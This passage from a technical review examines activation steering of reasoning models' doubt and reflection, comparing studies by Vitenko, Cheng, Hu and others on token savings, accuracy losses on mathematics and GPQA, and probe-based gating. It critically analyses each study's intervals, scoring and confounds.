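| 0.25 | 53.2 | 35% | 1.25% | −0.62 (−3.50 to +2.25) |
| 0.5 | 79.6 | 73% | 4.00% | −1.38 (−4.25 to +1.50) |
| 1.0 | 223.2 | 230% | 55.25% | −5.00 (−8.00 to −2.38) |

Adding the direction at the lowest strength nearly doubled the number of doubt paragraphs. The traces also grew longer, but that does not fully explain the increase, because doubt paragraphs rose from about 7.5 to 10.2 per thousand tokens.

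The extra doubt did not clearly improve accuracy, even though the model had many errors to correct. The tuning set is easy by school grade but hard for this model, which got only 54.2% of the answers right without steering. The interval at strength 0.25 still includes gains of up to about 2 points.

At strength 1.0, steering clearly hurt performance, and the 5-point fall in accuracy may understate the damage. The reported accuracy works out to about 49%, but only 44.75% of the outputs stayed below the token limit. Vitenko's stated rule is that an output at the limit counts as wrong, so he must have counted some of the cut-off outputs as correct here. Under the stated rule, accuracy would have fallen by at least 9 points.

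The usable steering strengths also differ between suppressing and adding reflection. At strength 1.0, suppression removes about 90% of the doubt paragraphs on easy GSM8K questions, and the model still answers nearly all the questions correctly. Steering in the opposite direction at the same strength makes most traces run out of tokens.

#### A direction built from predicted doubt

Vitenko also built a direction meant to add doubt. For his original direction, he had edited text descriptions of the model's activations, replacing predictions of doubt with predictions of an ordinary next step. For the new one, he edited the descriptions at the same 35 places in the same trace, but wrote that the next sentence would be "Wait, let me double-check that." Adding this direction made the outputs 3 to 15% longer, but the number of doubt paragraphs did not clearly change at any of the three strengths.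 The estimates ranged from 1.1 fewer to 1.3 more per trace, and every interval included zero.

The likely reason is that the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 chosen places, so many of the original descriptions probably predicted doubt too. In those cases, the edit would have changed little except the wording. The reconstructed activations did move less under this edit than under the original one (an average of 200 units compared with 288), and the changes were less similar from one place to the next.

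A separate test supports this explanation. Vitenko applied single edits at low strength and measured how often the next paragraph began with doubt. Where the model would normally have written an ordinary step, editing the description to predict doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%. With a random vector of the same length, it was 6.5%. Just before a "Wait", the share was already 96.5%, and the edit hardly changed it. A direction built from ordinary steps might have worked, then, but Vitenko did not build one.

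The failed direction was almost perpendicular to the original one, with a cosine of 0.022, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1. A direction that seems, from how it was built, to represent "more doubt" is therefore not necessarily the opposite of one that removes doubt, and it may not add any doubt.

### What happens to an answer when confidence falls

None of these tests shows what the extra reflection does to particular answers. Cheng and colleagues tested this by lowering a model's confidence just after it proposed an answer. For each model, they stopped traces at 500 proposed answers, 100 from each of five datasets, and let the model continue from each one four times while they steered every new token. In these experiments, subtracting the confidence direction makes the model doubt more.

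One GSM8K trace shows the behaviour. Carrie has ten $20 bills and 140 quarters, and spends all the quarters and three fifths of the bills. The distilled Qwen model has already worked out the correct total, $35 + $120 = $155. Without steering, it writes that it is confident and stops. When the researchers steer it towards lower confidence, it gives the same total, rereads the problem, concludes that it has accounted for everything, and then writes "Wait, hold on".

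To find out whether such doubt ever helps, Cheng and colleagues selected two groups of proposals. In the first, the proposed answer was wrong, but the model had proposed the right one elsewhere in the same trace or in another trace on the same problem. In the second, the proposed answer was right, but the model had settled on a wrong one in a trace on that problem. The table shows how many continuations changed from wrong to right in the first group and from right to wrong in the second.

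| Model | Confidence | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | unsteered | 42 of 260 (16%) | 20 of 272 (7%) |
| | lowered | 48 (18%) | 24 (9%) |
| | raised | 28 (11%) | 11 (4%) |
| Qwen 3 | unsteered | 36 of 228 (16%) | 19 of 160 (12%) |
| | lowered | 40 (18%) | 21 (13%) |
| | raised | 34 (15%) | 20 (12%) |
| Distilled Qwen | unsteered | 43 of 256 (17%) | 19 of 220 (9%) |
| | lowered | 48 (19%) | 28 (13%) |
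| | raised | 35 (14%) | 14 (6%) |

Lowering confidence led to more recoveries in all three models, but also to more losses. Across the models, there were 15 more recoveries and 15 more losses than without steering. Raising confidence had the reverse effect, with 24 fewer recoveries and 13 fewer losses. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, especially since each proposal contributed four continuations, but the pattern is plausible because doubt makes a model more likely to change its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

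Most of the time, the model didn't change its answer. With lowered confidence, it still ended on the same wrong answer in 70 to 73% of the continuations in the first group, compared with 72 to 80% without steering. In total, 31 fewer continuations ended on the original wrong answer with steering. Correct answers made up about half of that difference, and the rest was other wrong answers or no answer.

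Lowering the model's confidence at proposals before the last one in a trace added an average of 2,511 tokens and led it to propose an answer another three to six times. Over all 500 proposals, accuracy rose by 0.2 points in Olmo 3 and fell by 0.7 in Qwen 3 and 1.2 in the distilled model. These results use the settings that Cheng and colleagues considered best for each model while keeping accuracy close to its unsteered level, so the changes are small partly because of that choice.

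Stronger settings were much worse. At a strength of −0.5, Olmo 3 lost 5.2 points and Qwen 3 lost 41.2. The distilled model lost 7.0 points at −0.25, a strength that did not hurt Olmo 3. At such strengths, the models often reached the token limit without giving an answer.

### Could the balance be better on competition problems?

These results leave some room for a gain on hard problems, because a model that is usually wrong has fewer correct answers to lose. Pooling the three models, lowering confidence raised the recovery rate by 2.0 percentage points and the loss rate by 2.3. If $w$ is the share of such contested proposals that are wrong, the net change in the share of correct answers, in points, is roughly

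$$2.0\,w - 2.3\,(1-w)$$

The gain is zero when about 53% of the proposals are wrong. It is about 1.1 points if 80% are wrong, and only 2 points even if all are wrong. The calculation uses small counts and assumes the rates stay the same on harder problems, where a model may be less able to recognise a correct answer. It also covers only problems on which the model sometimes finds the right answer. If the model never finds it, more checking of the same attempts is unlikely to help.

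None of the five studies directly tests whether adding reflection helps on hard problems. Cheng and colleagues included AIME 2026 among their five datasets, but did not report recovery results or accuracy changes for each dataset separately. When they steered whole AIME traces from the start, they steered only towards higher confidence. The hardest problems Sun and colleagues used were level 5 of MATH. Chang and colleagues used school problems and short programs, and Du and colleagues used school problems and medical questions. Vitenko had 128 competition problems, but reports no results on them for either the reversed direction or the doubt-edit direction. He stopped testing the doubt-edit direction after it failed on the tuning set, following a rule he had set in advance.

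Such a test would also need a high token limit. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Olmo 3's unsteered AIME traces averaged 15,788 tokens. If steering lengthened them by 35%, as Vitenko's weakest reversed setting did on his problems, the average would be about 21,300. Many more traces would then probably be cut off at the usual limit of 32,768 tokens, which could hide a gain of a point or two from better checking.

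## Do directions found on mathematics work on science questions?

Most tests of steering stay within mathematics. Those that go beyond it often use GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. These questions differ in subject from those in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and they are also harder. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, gets about 95% of MATH-500 right and 72% of GPQA-Diamond. The answer format is different too, since GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple-choice, with four options each. If steering lowers accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, any of these differences could be the reason.

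The format affects how large a loss looks. Suppose a model can work out a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75\,k$$

If steering lowers $k$ by 2 points, accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. On mathematics problems without answer options, accuracy would fall by nearly the full 2 points, because a random guess would almost never be right.

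### Separating reflection from other reasoning

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test in *Reflection Steering*. They used 150 of the MATH-500 problems for fitting. For the 30B model, their direction was the difference between the mean activations under prompts that encouraged reflection and under prompts that told the model to commit without revisiting its work. To reduce noise, they kept only the part of this direction that lay within the main components of the activations.

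The resulting direction $\tilde d$ may still contain things that all reasoning has in common, and weakening those could damage the solution. Much as Zhuang and colleagues removed information about the question, Hu and colleagues therefore subtract the part that points along the average activation:

$$d = \tilde d - \mu\,(\mu \cdot \tilde d)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over reflective and non-reflective text together, scaled to length one. They acknowledge that $\mu$ is a simple stand-in for general reasoning and that the subtraction removes only one source of overlap.

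They then chose layers by steering one at a time on 20 of the 150 problems and keeping those where stronger steering steadily reduced reflection phrases without causing endless repetition. This left 14 of 44 candidate layers. At these layers, they removed part of each activation's component along $d$, as Huang and colleagues did with their overthinking direction. Here, though, $\alpha$ is the share of the component that remains, so smaller values mean stronger steering and $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing.

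### The same settings on GPQA-Diamond

Hu and colleagues used the same direction, layers and strength on GPQA-Diamond without refitting anything. The table gives averages over three runs with $\alpha = 0.7$ and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Test | Tokens | Saving | Accuracy | Change, points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,679 → 3,657 | 21.8% | 95.1 → 94.9% | −0.1 (−0.6 to +0.3) |
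| The 350 MATH-500 problems outside the fit set | 4,796 → 3,674 | 23.4% | 95.3 → 95.4% | +0.1 (−0.5 to +0.7) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7,091 → 5,605 | 21.0% | 71.9 → 70.4% | −1.5 (−4.4 to +1.2) |

Almost all of the saving carried over to science questions. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which counts accuracy as preserved only if the whole 90% interval for the change in accuracy lies within one point of zero. Both mathematical sets passed, but GPQA, the science set, failed.

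The failure doesn't establish a loss, because the interval includes zero. GPQA's interval extends about 2.8 points in each direction, so even an observed change of zero would have failed the one-point margin. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing this one to one point in each direction would take roughly 1,500 similar questions instead of 198.

Results at stronger settings give some reason to suspect a real loss. GPQA accuracy was 69.7% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 68.9% at $\alpha = 0$, which is 3 points below the unsteered score. On MATH-500, the same settings lowered accuracy by 0.5 and 1.6 points. But every setting was tested on the same 198 GPQA questions, so the GPQA results are not independent.

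The contrast with mathematics may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Hu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.7$ after seeing results on all three sets, including GPQA. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on 500 new MATH problems, steering again saved 21.0% of tokens, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The lower bound on that change was −1.7 points, so the result missed their one-point criterion.

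They also used GPQA to check which steps of the method matter. Steering all 44 candidate layers saved only slightly more tokens than steering the 14 selected on mathematics (22.1% compared with 20.9%), but accuracy was 4 points lower, so the selected layers were a good choice for science too.

The evidence for subtracting the average activation is weaker. Without that step, accuracy was 3.5 points lower, a difference of seven questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the step protects useful reasoning. But the uncorrected direction also saved 43.4% of tokens, about twice as many as the corrected direction. At full strength, the corrected direction saved only 24.3% and lost nearly as much accuracy. The lower accuracy could therefore come from stronger steering, and a fair comparison would match the two directions by tokens saved.

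#### Two other models

Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. These models responded less to the contrasting prompts, so the researchers searched for phrases to separate reflective steps from ordinary ones.

| Model | Test | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 6.6% | 93.6 → 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 9.6% | 57.6 → 56.1% |
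| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 26.4% | 75.6 → 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 15.8% | 65.2 → 63.1% |

The GPQA losses amount to three questions for Qwen3-8B and four for QwQ-32B. All three models lost more on GPQA than on mathematics, which may be meaningful, but each difference is small. The MATH-500 score for QwQ-32B is also suspiciously low, since Chen and colleagues measured 90.4% for an earlier preview version. The strict scoring may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected format.

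Steering shortened longer traces by a smaller percentage. For the 30B model on MATH-500, the rank correlation between a trace's unsteered length and the percentage saved was −0.26 at $\alpha = 0.7$ and −0.42 at $\alpha = 0$. The true relationship may be stronger, because a trace that is unusually long by chance will probably have a shorter steered counterpart, which inflates the percentage saved.

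Steering saved less on GPQA than on the mathematics set for QwQ-32B, almost the same on both for the 30B model, and more on GPQA for Qwen3-8B. All three models write much more on GPQA, so if long traces indicate hard problems, steering should have saved less there for all of them. Hu and colleagues did not report the correlation for GPQA, so it may not hold for science questions.

### CREST and ReflCtrl on GPQA

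In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) steer attention heads instead of the residual stream. Their method, CREST, finds the heads whose activations best distinguish reflective from routine paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, it removes from each of these heads' activations the component along that head's average reflective activation, then rescales the result to the original length. Zhang, Wu and colleagues calibrated CREST only on MATH-500.

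On GPQA-Diamond, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B scored 70.2% both with and without steering, but used 6.0% fewer tokens with it. Steering the distilled 32B Qwen model raised its score from 32.3% to 40.9%, with 12.8% fewer tokens. The 32.3% baseline is doubtful, because it is close to the 25% expected from random guessing and Cheng and colleagues measured 60.5% for the same model without steering. Zhang and colleagues' scoring program may have missed many correct answers, in which case steering could have raised the score just by making answers easier for the program to read.

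Hu and colleagues ran CREST themselves on the 30B model and got worse results. On GPQA it saved 3.4% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and on MATH-500 it made the traces 8% longer. They used CREST's default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

They also tested the method from *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its direction is the difference between the mean activations of reflective steps and other steps in GSM8K traces, taken at the first token of each step. The method steers only at those tokens. On GPQA, it cut the 30B model's token use by 17.7% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, the same loss as with Reflection Steering. For Qwen3-8B, it cut token use by only 2.3%, and accuracy again fell by 1.5 points, as it did with Reflection Steering. That loss amounts to three questions and may be chance, since the steering hardly shortened the traces.

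### Confidence directions from mathematics

Cheng and colleagues also computed a direction from GPQA itself, so they can separate the effect of the direction's source from that of the test set. Their confidence direction contrasts answers that a model rates with high and low confidence. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of a backtracking word after 100 proposed answers on GPQA. The first value is for subtracting the direction, and the second is for adding it.

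| Model | Direction from mathematics | Direction from GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +25.9 / −17.8 (AIME) | +8.5 / −9.8 |
| Qwen 3 | +30.2 / −22.9 (AIME) | +27.2 / −13.8 |
| Distilled Qwen | +31.0 / −39.1 (GSM8K) | +27.5 / −29.2 |

The mathematical directions that performed best overall in each model worked better on science questions than the direction found on science questions did. This result does not depend on choosing the best directions, because in every model the directions from each of the three mathematical sets had a larger combined effect on GPQA than GPQA's own direction did.

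One example is a chemistry question about a chain of reactions starting from cyclohexanone. Qwen 3 first concludes that the final product is cyclopentanol, with six distinct kinds of hydrogen atom. Without steering, it then commits to that option. When the researchers subtract the confidence direction, it writes that the product may be something else and starts to recheck the steps.

Directions found on science questions also seem to work on mathematics. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that reflection directions from GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 have a high cosine similarity in a small distilled Qwen model. On MATH-500, the GPQA-Diamond direction produced gains similar to those from the MATH-500 direction.

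In tests on whole traces, Cheng and colleagues added the confidence direction found on mathematics at a low strength, either from the start or after the first 5,000 tokens. They also tested on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers science and general knowledge and has up to ten options per question.

| Model | Steering | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
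| Olmo 3 | none | 61.5% | 12,686 | 71.9% | 6,086 |
| | from the start | 58.8% | 10,966 (−14%) | 71.1% | 4,864 (−20%) |
| | after 5,000 | 62.1% | 11,357 (−10%) | 71.4% | 5,547 (−9%) |
| Qwen 3 | none | 67.0% | 7,781 | 76.0% | 3,904 |
| | from the start | 67.4% | 7,299 (−6%) | 75.0% | 3,660 (−6%) |
| | after 5,000 | 67.7% | 7,713 (−1%) | 76.2% | 3,850 (−1%) |
| Distilled Qwen | none | 60.5% | 6,753 | 70.2% | 3,717 |
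| | from the start | 59.2% | 5,471 (−19%) | 72.5% | 3,028 (−19%) |
| | after 5,000 | 62.2% | 6,145 (−9%) | 70.6% | 3,368 (−9%) |

Steering shortened the traces in all twelve comparisons. When steering began immediately, GPQA accuracy fell by 2.7 points for Olmo 3 and 1.3 for the distilled model, and rose slightly for Qwen 3. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by about a point for Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 but rose by 2.3 points for the distilled model. When steering was delayed, no model lost accuracy on GPQA, and MMLU-Pro scores changed by at most half a point.

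Most of these changes are too small to interpret individually, because Hu and colleagues' interval on the same GPQA questions was nearly 3 points either way. The delay also leaves traces shorter than 5,000 tokens unchanged, probably including most of those on MMLU-Pro.

### Subject or difficulty?

In Cheng and colleagues' results, difficulty seems to explain the losses better than the change of subject does. Steering from the start lowered accuracy on AIME's hard mathematics problems in all three models, but on GPQA's science questions in only two. If the change of subject had caused the losses, a direction found on mathematics should have done less harm on AIME than on GPQA.

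Yan and colleagues' own tests suggest the opposite for a smaller model. They applied their GSM8K direction to Python programming problems (HumanEval) and three multiple-choice subjects from MMLU, but not to GPQA. The table shows results for the distilled 8B Llama model at the strongest suppression, ordered by its unsteered accuracy.

| Test | Unsteered accuracy | Change, points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
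| GSM8K | 90.1% | −1.8 | 48.5% |
| High-school computer science | 87.3% | −7.7 | 25.6% |
| MATH-500 | 86.0% | −3.8 | 31.6% |
| HumanEval | 84.4% | +1.4 | 22.0% |
| Formal logic | 62.1% | −1.6 | 32.9% |
| Professional accounting | 56.5% | −6.4 | 30.7% |

This model's losses did not increase with difficulty. It lost the most on computer science, where it had answered 87% of questions correctly, and little on formal logic, where it had answered 62% correctly. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the format cannot explain the difference. Across models, however, losses were not generally larger outside mathematics. The distilled 14B Qwen model lost 2.2 points on MATH-500 and at most 0.8 on any of the MMLU subjects, while QwQ-32B barely changed on any of them.

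Average accuracy is also a crude measure of difficulty. Yan and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often the Llama model solved them in ten attempts. Strong suppression reduced accuracy by 3.2 points and token use by 33% on problems the model solved more than 80% of the time, by 6.8 points and 26% on those it solved 50 to 80% of the time, and by 0.2 points and 20% on the rest. A model has few correct answers to lose on problems it almost never solves, so accuracy may fall most on problems it solves only sometimes, though the middle group had only 41 problems. GPQA probably contains more of these sometimes-solved problems for the 30B model than MATH-500 does, which could produce a larger loss even if the subject made no difference.

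Overall, moving from mathematics to science does not seem to weaken a direction's effect on behaviour, and none of these studies shows that the change of subject lowers accuracy. The difficulty of GPQA's questions is a plausible cause of the accuracy losses there, but no study has isolated its effect.

Such a study would compare easy and hard questions within one science, such as chemistry, all with the same number of answer options. It would sort the questions by how often the unsteered model solves them, using separate runs from those that measure the effect of steering. Otherwise, some questions would count as easy only because of lucky guesses. Comparing these questions with multiple-choice mathematics questions that have the same solve rates would then show the effect of the subject. GPQA-Diamond is too small to divide by difficulty and science, but MMLU-Pro has far more questions than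 the 200 that Cheng and colleagues used.

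## Can steering spare the checks that a hard problem needs?

In Vitenko's tests, steering against doubt lowered accuracy only slightly on school problems but much more on competition problems. One possible explanation is that on an easy problem, the model usually has the right answer when it writes "Wait", so removing the check only saves tokens. On a hard problem, more of the checks may correct mistakes. If so, a method that removed only the needless checks could save most of those tokens without lowering accuracy. Vitenko considers this explanation for his own results, and he tried two ways of steering more selectively.

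### Counting productive and redundant checks

Vitenko started with 1,000 unsteered traces by Qwen3-1.7B on MATH training problems from levels 3 to 5. Each doubt paragraph starts a "doubt episode", which ends at the next doubt paragraph, after four paragraphs, or when the reasoning ends, whichever comes first. He interrupted the model just before each episode and again at its end to make it give an answer, and used the two answers to label the episode.

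| Label | Answer before → after | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | wrong → right | 769 | 1.8% |
| Redundant | right → same right answer | 18,026 | 41.4% |
| Failed | wrong → wrong | 24,188 | 55.6% |
| Harmful | right → wrong | 520 | 1.2% |

Another 36 episodes fit none of these labels. Few checks corrected a wrong answer, and about two thirds as many made a correct answer wrong.

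The labels are only a rough guide to which checks the model needs. Productive episodes outnumber harmful ones by 249, a surplus of about one for every four traces. If steering deleted all the episodes and changed nothing else, accuracy could fall by about 25 points. But when Vitenko removed about nine in ten doubt paragraphs on MATH-500, accuracy fell by only 3 points overall and 8 points at level 5, so the steered model must often reach the right answer in some other way.

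A check can be wrongly counted as productive because an episode can contain several paragraphs of ordinary calculation. A model interrupted halfway through a solution may give a wrong answer only because it hasn't finished, and the next few paragraphs would then count as a productive check even if the doubt contributed nothing. Vitenko points out the opposite error, that a check counted as redundant may confirm a necessary condition or prevent a later mistake.

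The counts also combine all three levels, so they don't show whether productive checks are more common on harder problems. In a second sample, which included only problems from levels 4 and 5, unsteered traces contained 3.5 productive episodes for every 100 redundant ones, compared with 4.3 in the first sample. The explanation predicts an increase rather than this decrease, but the comparison is weak because the two samples overlap in difficulty.

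### Does steering hurt wherever the model makes mistakes?

On some problems where the model makes many mistakes, steering barely lowers accuracy, though the loss should be large if it comes from removing repairs. Vitenko's model got 63.3% right without steering on the 322 GSM8K test questions that were harder for it, and steering changed its accuracy by only −0.16 points (95% interval −2.25 to +1.86). On the competition problems, the model got 50.0% right without steering, and steering lowered its accuracy by 7.0 points.

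Another experiment tested what a model gains by continuing to think after it has settled on an answer. Vitenko used 387 of his tuning problems, nearly all from GSM8K. He made the model give its current answer at each paragraph break and treated the answer as settled when four consecutive answers agreed. This typically took about 540 tokens. He then continued from the same text in five ways.

| What happens after the answer settles | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
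|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the thinking and let the model write its answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Continue without steering | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Continue with Vitenko's direction | 53.0% | 588 |
| Continue with a difference-of-means direction | 54.5% | 1,468 |

The later thinking was useful, because ending it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and by 7.1 points where the settled answer was wrong. The model steered with Vitenko's direction used a quarter as much further thinking as the unsteered model and did about as well, although the interval includes a loss of 3.2 points. In the first two rows, the model scored ten points higher when it could write out its answer normally than when it was forced to answer, so forced answers can be unreliable.

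The model could therefore repair errors on these school problems without most of its doubt paragraphs. Competition problems may require longer checks that the model begins only after expressing doubt. But steering may also harm competition solutions in other ways. With full-strength steering, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its competition traces, and adding a vector at every paragraph break could also disrupt an argument. When a language-model judge read correct level-5 solutions, it accepted 30 of 40 unsteered solutions and 27 of 40 steered solutions as teaching examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vitenko acknowledges that his tests do not separate the loss of useful checks from other effects of steering.

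### Two kinds of check, one direction

In his first attempt at selective steering, Vitenko rebuilt the direction using only the paragraph breaks before redundant episodes of doubt, so that it might leave productive ones alone. For comparison, he built one direction from productive episodes and another from all episodes. The cosine between any two of the three was 0.98 to 0.99.

The redundant-only direction behaved like the original. On 400 problems from levels 4 and 5, it saved 30.2% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The original saved 29.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

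An invented example with two numbers per activation shows why subtracting one of two such similar directions cannot remove redundant checks and keep productive ones. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) before an ordinary step, (5, 0.5) before a redundant check and (5, −0.5) before a productive one. The first number represents the start of a check, and the second its kind. The directions for the two kinds are therefore (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), which have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the redundant direction turns (5, 0.5) into (0, 0), but it also turns (5, −0.5) into (0, −1). The first number is now zero in both, so the model makes neither check.

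A probe could still tell the two kinds of check apart from the second number, if individual activations do not vary too much around the averages. Steering along the second number alone would not help, because it would change the kind of check the model seems about to make, but the model would still start a check. To remove one kind and keep the other, the researcher has to read the second number and use it to decide whether to change the first.

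The fixed passage in Vitenko's method makes his directions more alike, so the high cosines do not prove that the model represents both kinds of check in nearly the same way. Directions computed by difference of means might differ more, though they would also share whatever distinguishes any check from an ordinary step.

### Why a good probe can make a poor gate

In his second attempt, Vitenko kept the original direction but used a probe to decide where to apply it. He trained two linear probes on the model's activations and measured them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

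The first probe used the activation just before a doubt paragraph to predict whether the episode would be productive or redundant. Its AUC was 0.75, but it may only have detected wrong answers. By definition, a productive episode starts from a wrong answer and a redundant one from a right answer. Vitenko left out failed episodes, which also start from wrong answers. Failed episodes are 31 times as common as productive ones, so detecting a wrong answer is little help in predicting whether a check will correct it.

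At each paragraph break, the second probe predicted whether a productive episode would start next, with an AUC of 0.84. However, only 769 of the 150,501 breaks in its data came before a productive episode, and AUC does not reflect this rarity.

Vitenko set the gate to fire at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores. In traces he had not used for training, it caught 36.6% of the productive episodes. Out of 10,000 breaks, about 51 would come before a productive episode. The gate would fire at 1,000 breaks and catch about 19 of the 51, whereas firing at 1,000 random breaks would catch about 5. The gate's other 981 firings would be false alarms.

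When the gate fired during generation, Vitenko stopped steering at that break and the next three. As a control, he skipped blocks of four breaks at random, at a rate that left about the same share of breaks unsteered (28%). On 400 problems from levels 4 and 5, accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random skipping. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +0.6 points, so the gate is unlikely to have preserved much more accuracy than random skipping. The gate also saved a smaller share of tokens, 20.1% compared with 29.5%.

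Vitenko then labelled the episodes in 200 traces from each condition. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Steering | Productive episodes per trace | Redundant episodes per trace | Productive per 100 redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 21.125 | 3.5 |
| At every break after a short delay | 0.115 | 1.255 | 9.2 |
| With random skipping | 0.24 | 2.91 | 8.2 |
| With the gate | 0.48 | 7.595 | 6.3 |

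The gate often fired at the start of a run of doubt and let the whole run continue, so it saved less. It kept twice as many productive episodes as random skipping but did not improve accuracy. The model may have reached many of the same right answers without those episodes. The gate also gave harmful checks more chance to occur, and the table does not include those.

The probe may also have worked less well during steering because Vitenko trained it on unsteered traces. Steering alters the earlier text and activations, which may change the signs of a coming repair. The probe did fire slightly more often than planned, at 12.1% of breaks. Vitenko concludes only that these two methods failed, and suggests that a better gate would need labels that include necessary case analysis as well as error correction.

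### Varying the dose

A gate turns steering on or off, but a method could also vary the steering strength from problem to problem. Cheng and colleagues did a crude version of this by waiting 5,000 tokens before steering, which leaves short traces unsteered. He and Tang (2025), in *Learning to Ponder*, trained a small network to choose the strength.

Their method, FR-Ponder, starts with a direction that contrasts prompts asking for step-by-step thinking with prompts asking for a direct answer. The network has fewer than a million parameters. It reads the model's activation and decides whether to add a little more of the direction or stop. If it continues, it reads the changed activation and decides again, up to eight times. Each addition is smaller than the last, so after $K$ additions the total strength is

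$$\alpha_0\left(1 + e^{-\beta} + \dots + e^{-\beta(K-1)}\right) = \alpha_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\beta K}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the size of the first addition and $\beta$ sets how quickly the additions shrink. With $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one addition gives a strength of 1, three give 1.97, and the total never exceeds 2.54. He and Tang trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalising computation. They say the network makes the decision for each token, but in their training algorithm it does so only once, at the end of the prompt. As trained, the method can adapt to the problem but cannot protect a particular check within a trace.

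The table shows accuracy in per cent when the model was prompted to solve the problem step by step, first without FR-Ponder and then with it.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 38 → 47 | 26 → 31 | 8 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78 → 80 | 49 → 44 | 8 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 → 87 | 51 → 54 | 11 → 7 |

The method helped all three models on GSM8K, but the results on the harder sets were mixed. He and Tang report that the method's advantage over step-by-step prompting grows with difficulty, from 5% on the easiest problems to 31% on the hardest, but the GPQA results in the table do not show this pattern.

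A token limit probably influenced all of these results. He and Tang allowed only 500 new tokens, and the unsteered answers averaged exactly 500 on MATH-500 and GPQA, so apparently all of them reached the limit. With FR-Ponder, the average on MATH-500 was about 420 to 426 tokens, so some of the gains could come from answers that now finished within the limit. The GPQA scores are also far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many responses contained no answer that could be scored.

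The models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, which do not write the long traces that reflection steering shortens. The main comparison in He and Tang's paper is with unsteered models, so it cannot separate the benefit of varying the dose from the benefit of steering at all. A fixed dose with the same average strength would be a better comparison. In one of their examples, the network makes two steering additions for a simple sum and seven for a competition problem, so it may well respond to difficulty, but that does not show that the larger dose helped.

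### Could the model's own sense of difficulty set the dose?

A model's activations on the prompt contain information about how hard a problem is, as Lugoloobi and Russell found with their linear probes. A researcher could use such a probe to reduce the strength of steering on hard problems, for example by setting

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1 - d)$$

where $d$ is the predicted difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\alpha_0 = 1$, a problem rated 0.2 would receive a strength of 0.8, and one rated 0.9 would receive 0.1. The probe would have to predict difficulty for the model, though, and this is the kind that Lugoloobi and Russell's probes predicted less well. They also found that a probe for difficulty based on language models' success rates became less accurate as reinforcement learning improved the model.

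Lugoloobi and Russell used the probe for a different kind of steering. They trained a probe on AMC problems and added its coefficients, as a direction, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on MATH-500. A strength of −3, which shifts the activations toward those of easier problems, raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty. Positive strengths, which shift them toward those of harder problems, generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, though +1 helped on hard ones.

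One of their examples suggests where the gain comes from. The problem gives the sums of some positive numbers, of their squares and of their cubes, and asks how many numbers there are. Without steering, the model repeats the fragment "legitim" until it reaches the length limit. At a steering strength of −3, it writes a short solution that uses Python and reaches the correct answer, 64. Lugoloobi and Russell report that steering at this strength also shortened the output and increased the use of code on most other questions. The improvement may therefore come from ending loops and changing the style of the solution, so it does not show that treating a hard problem as easy makes a model reason better about it.

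Positive and negative strengths have opposite effects even though both add a vector of the same length, so the result depends on which way the vector points. This is only a partial control, because a random vector and its reverse could also have different effects, particularly in a model prone to loops. To link the gain to difficulty itself, a researcher would have to compare the direction with many random ones and check that steering still helps when the model's unsteered answers finish normally.

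Measuring difficulty during the reasoning raises a further problem, because difficulty and length are hard to separate. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied the path that a model's activations follow as it writes. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true). For each path they computed its directness:

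$$\text{directness} = \frac{\text{distance from start to end}}{\text{total length of the path}}$$

A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 north has a length of 7 but ends 5 units from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Longer paths are usually less direct. A random walk with four times as many steps, for instance, is about half as direct.

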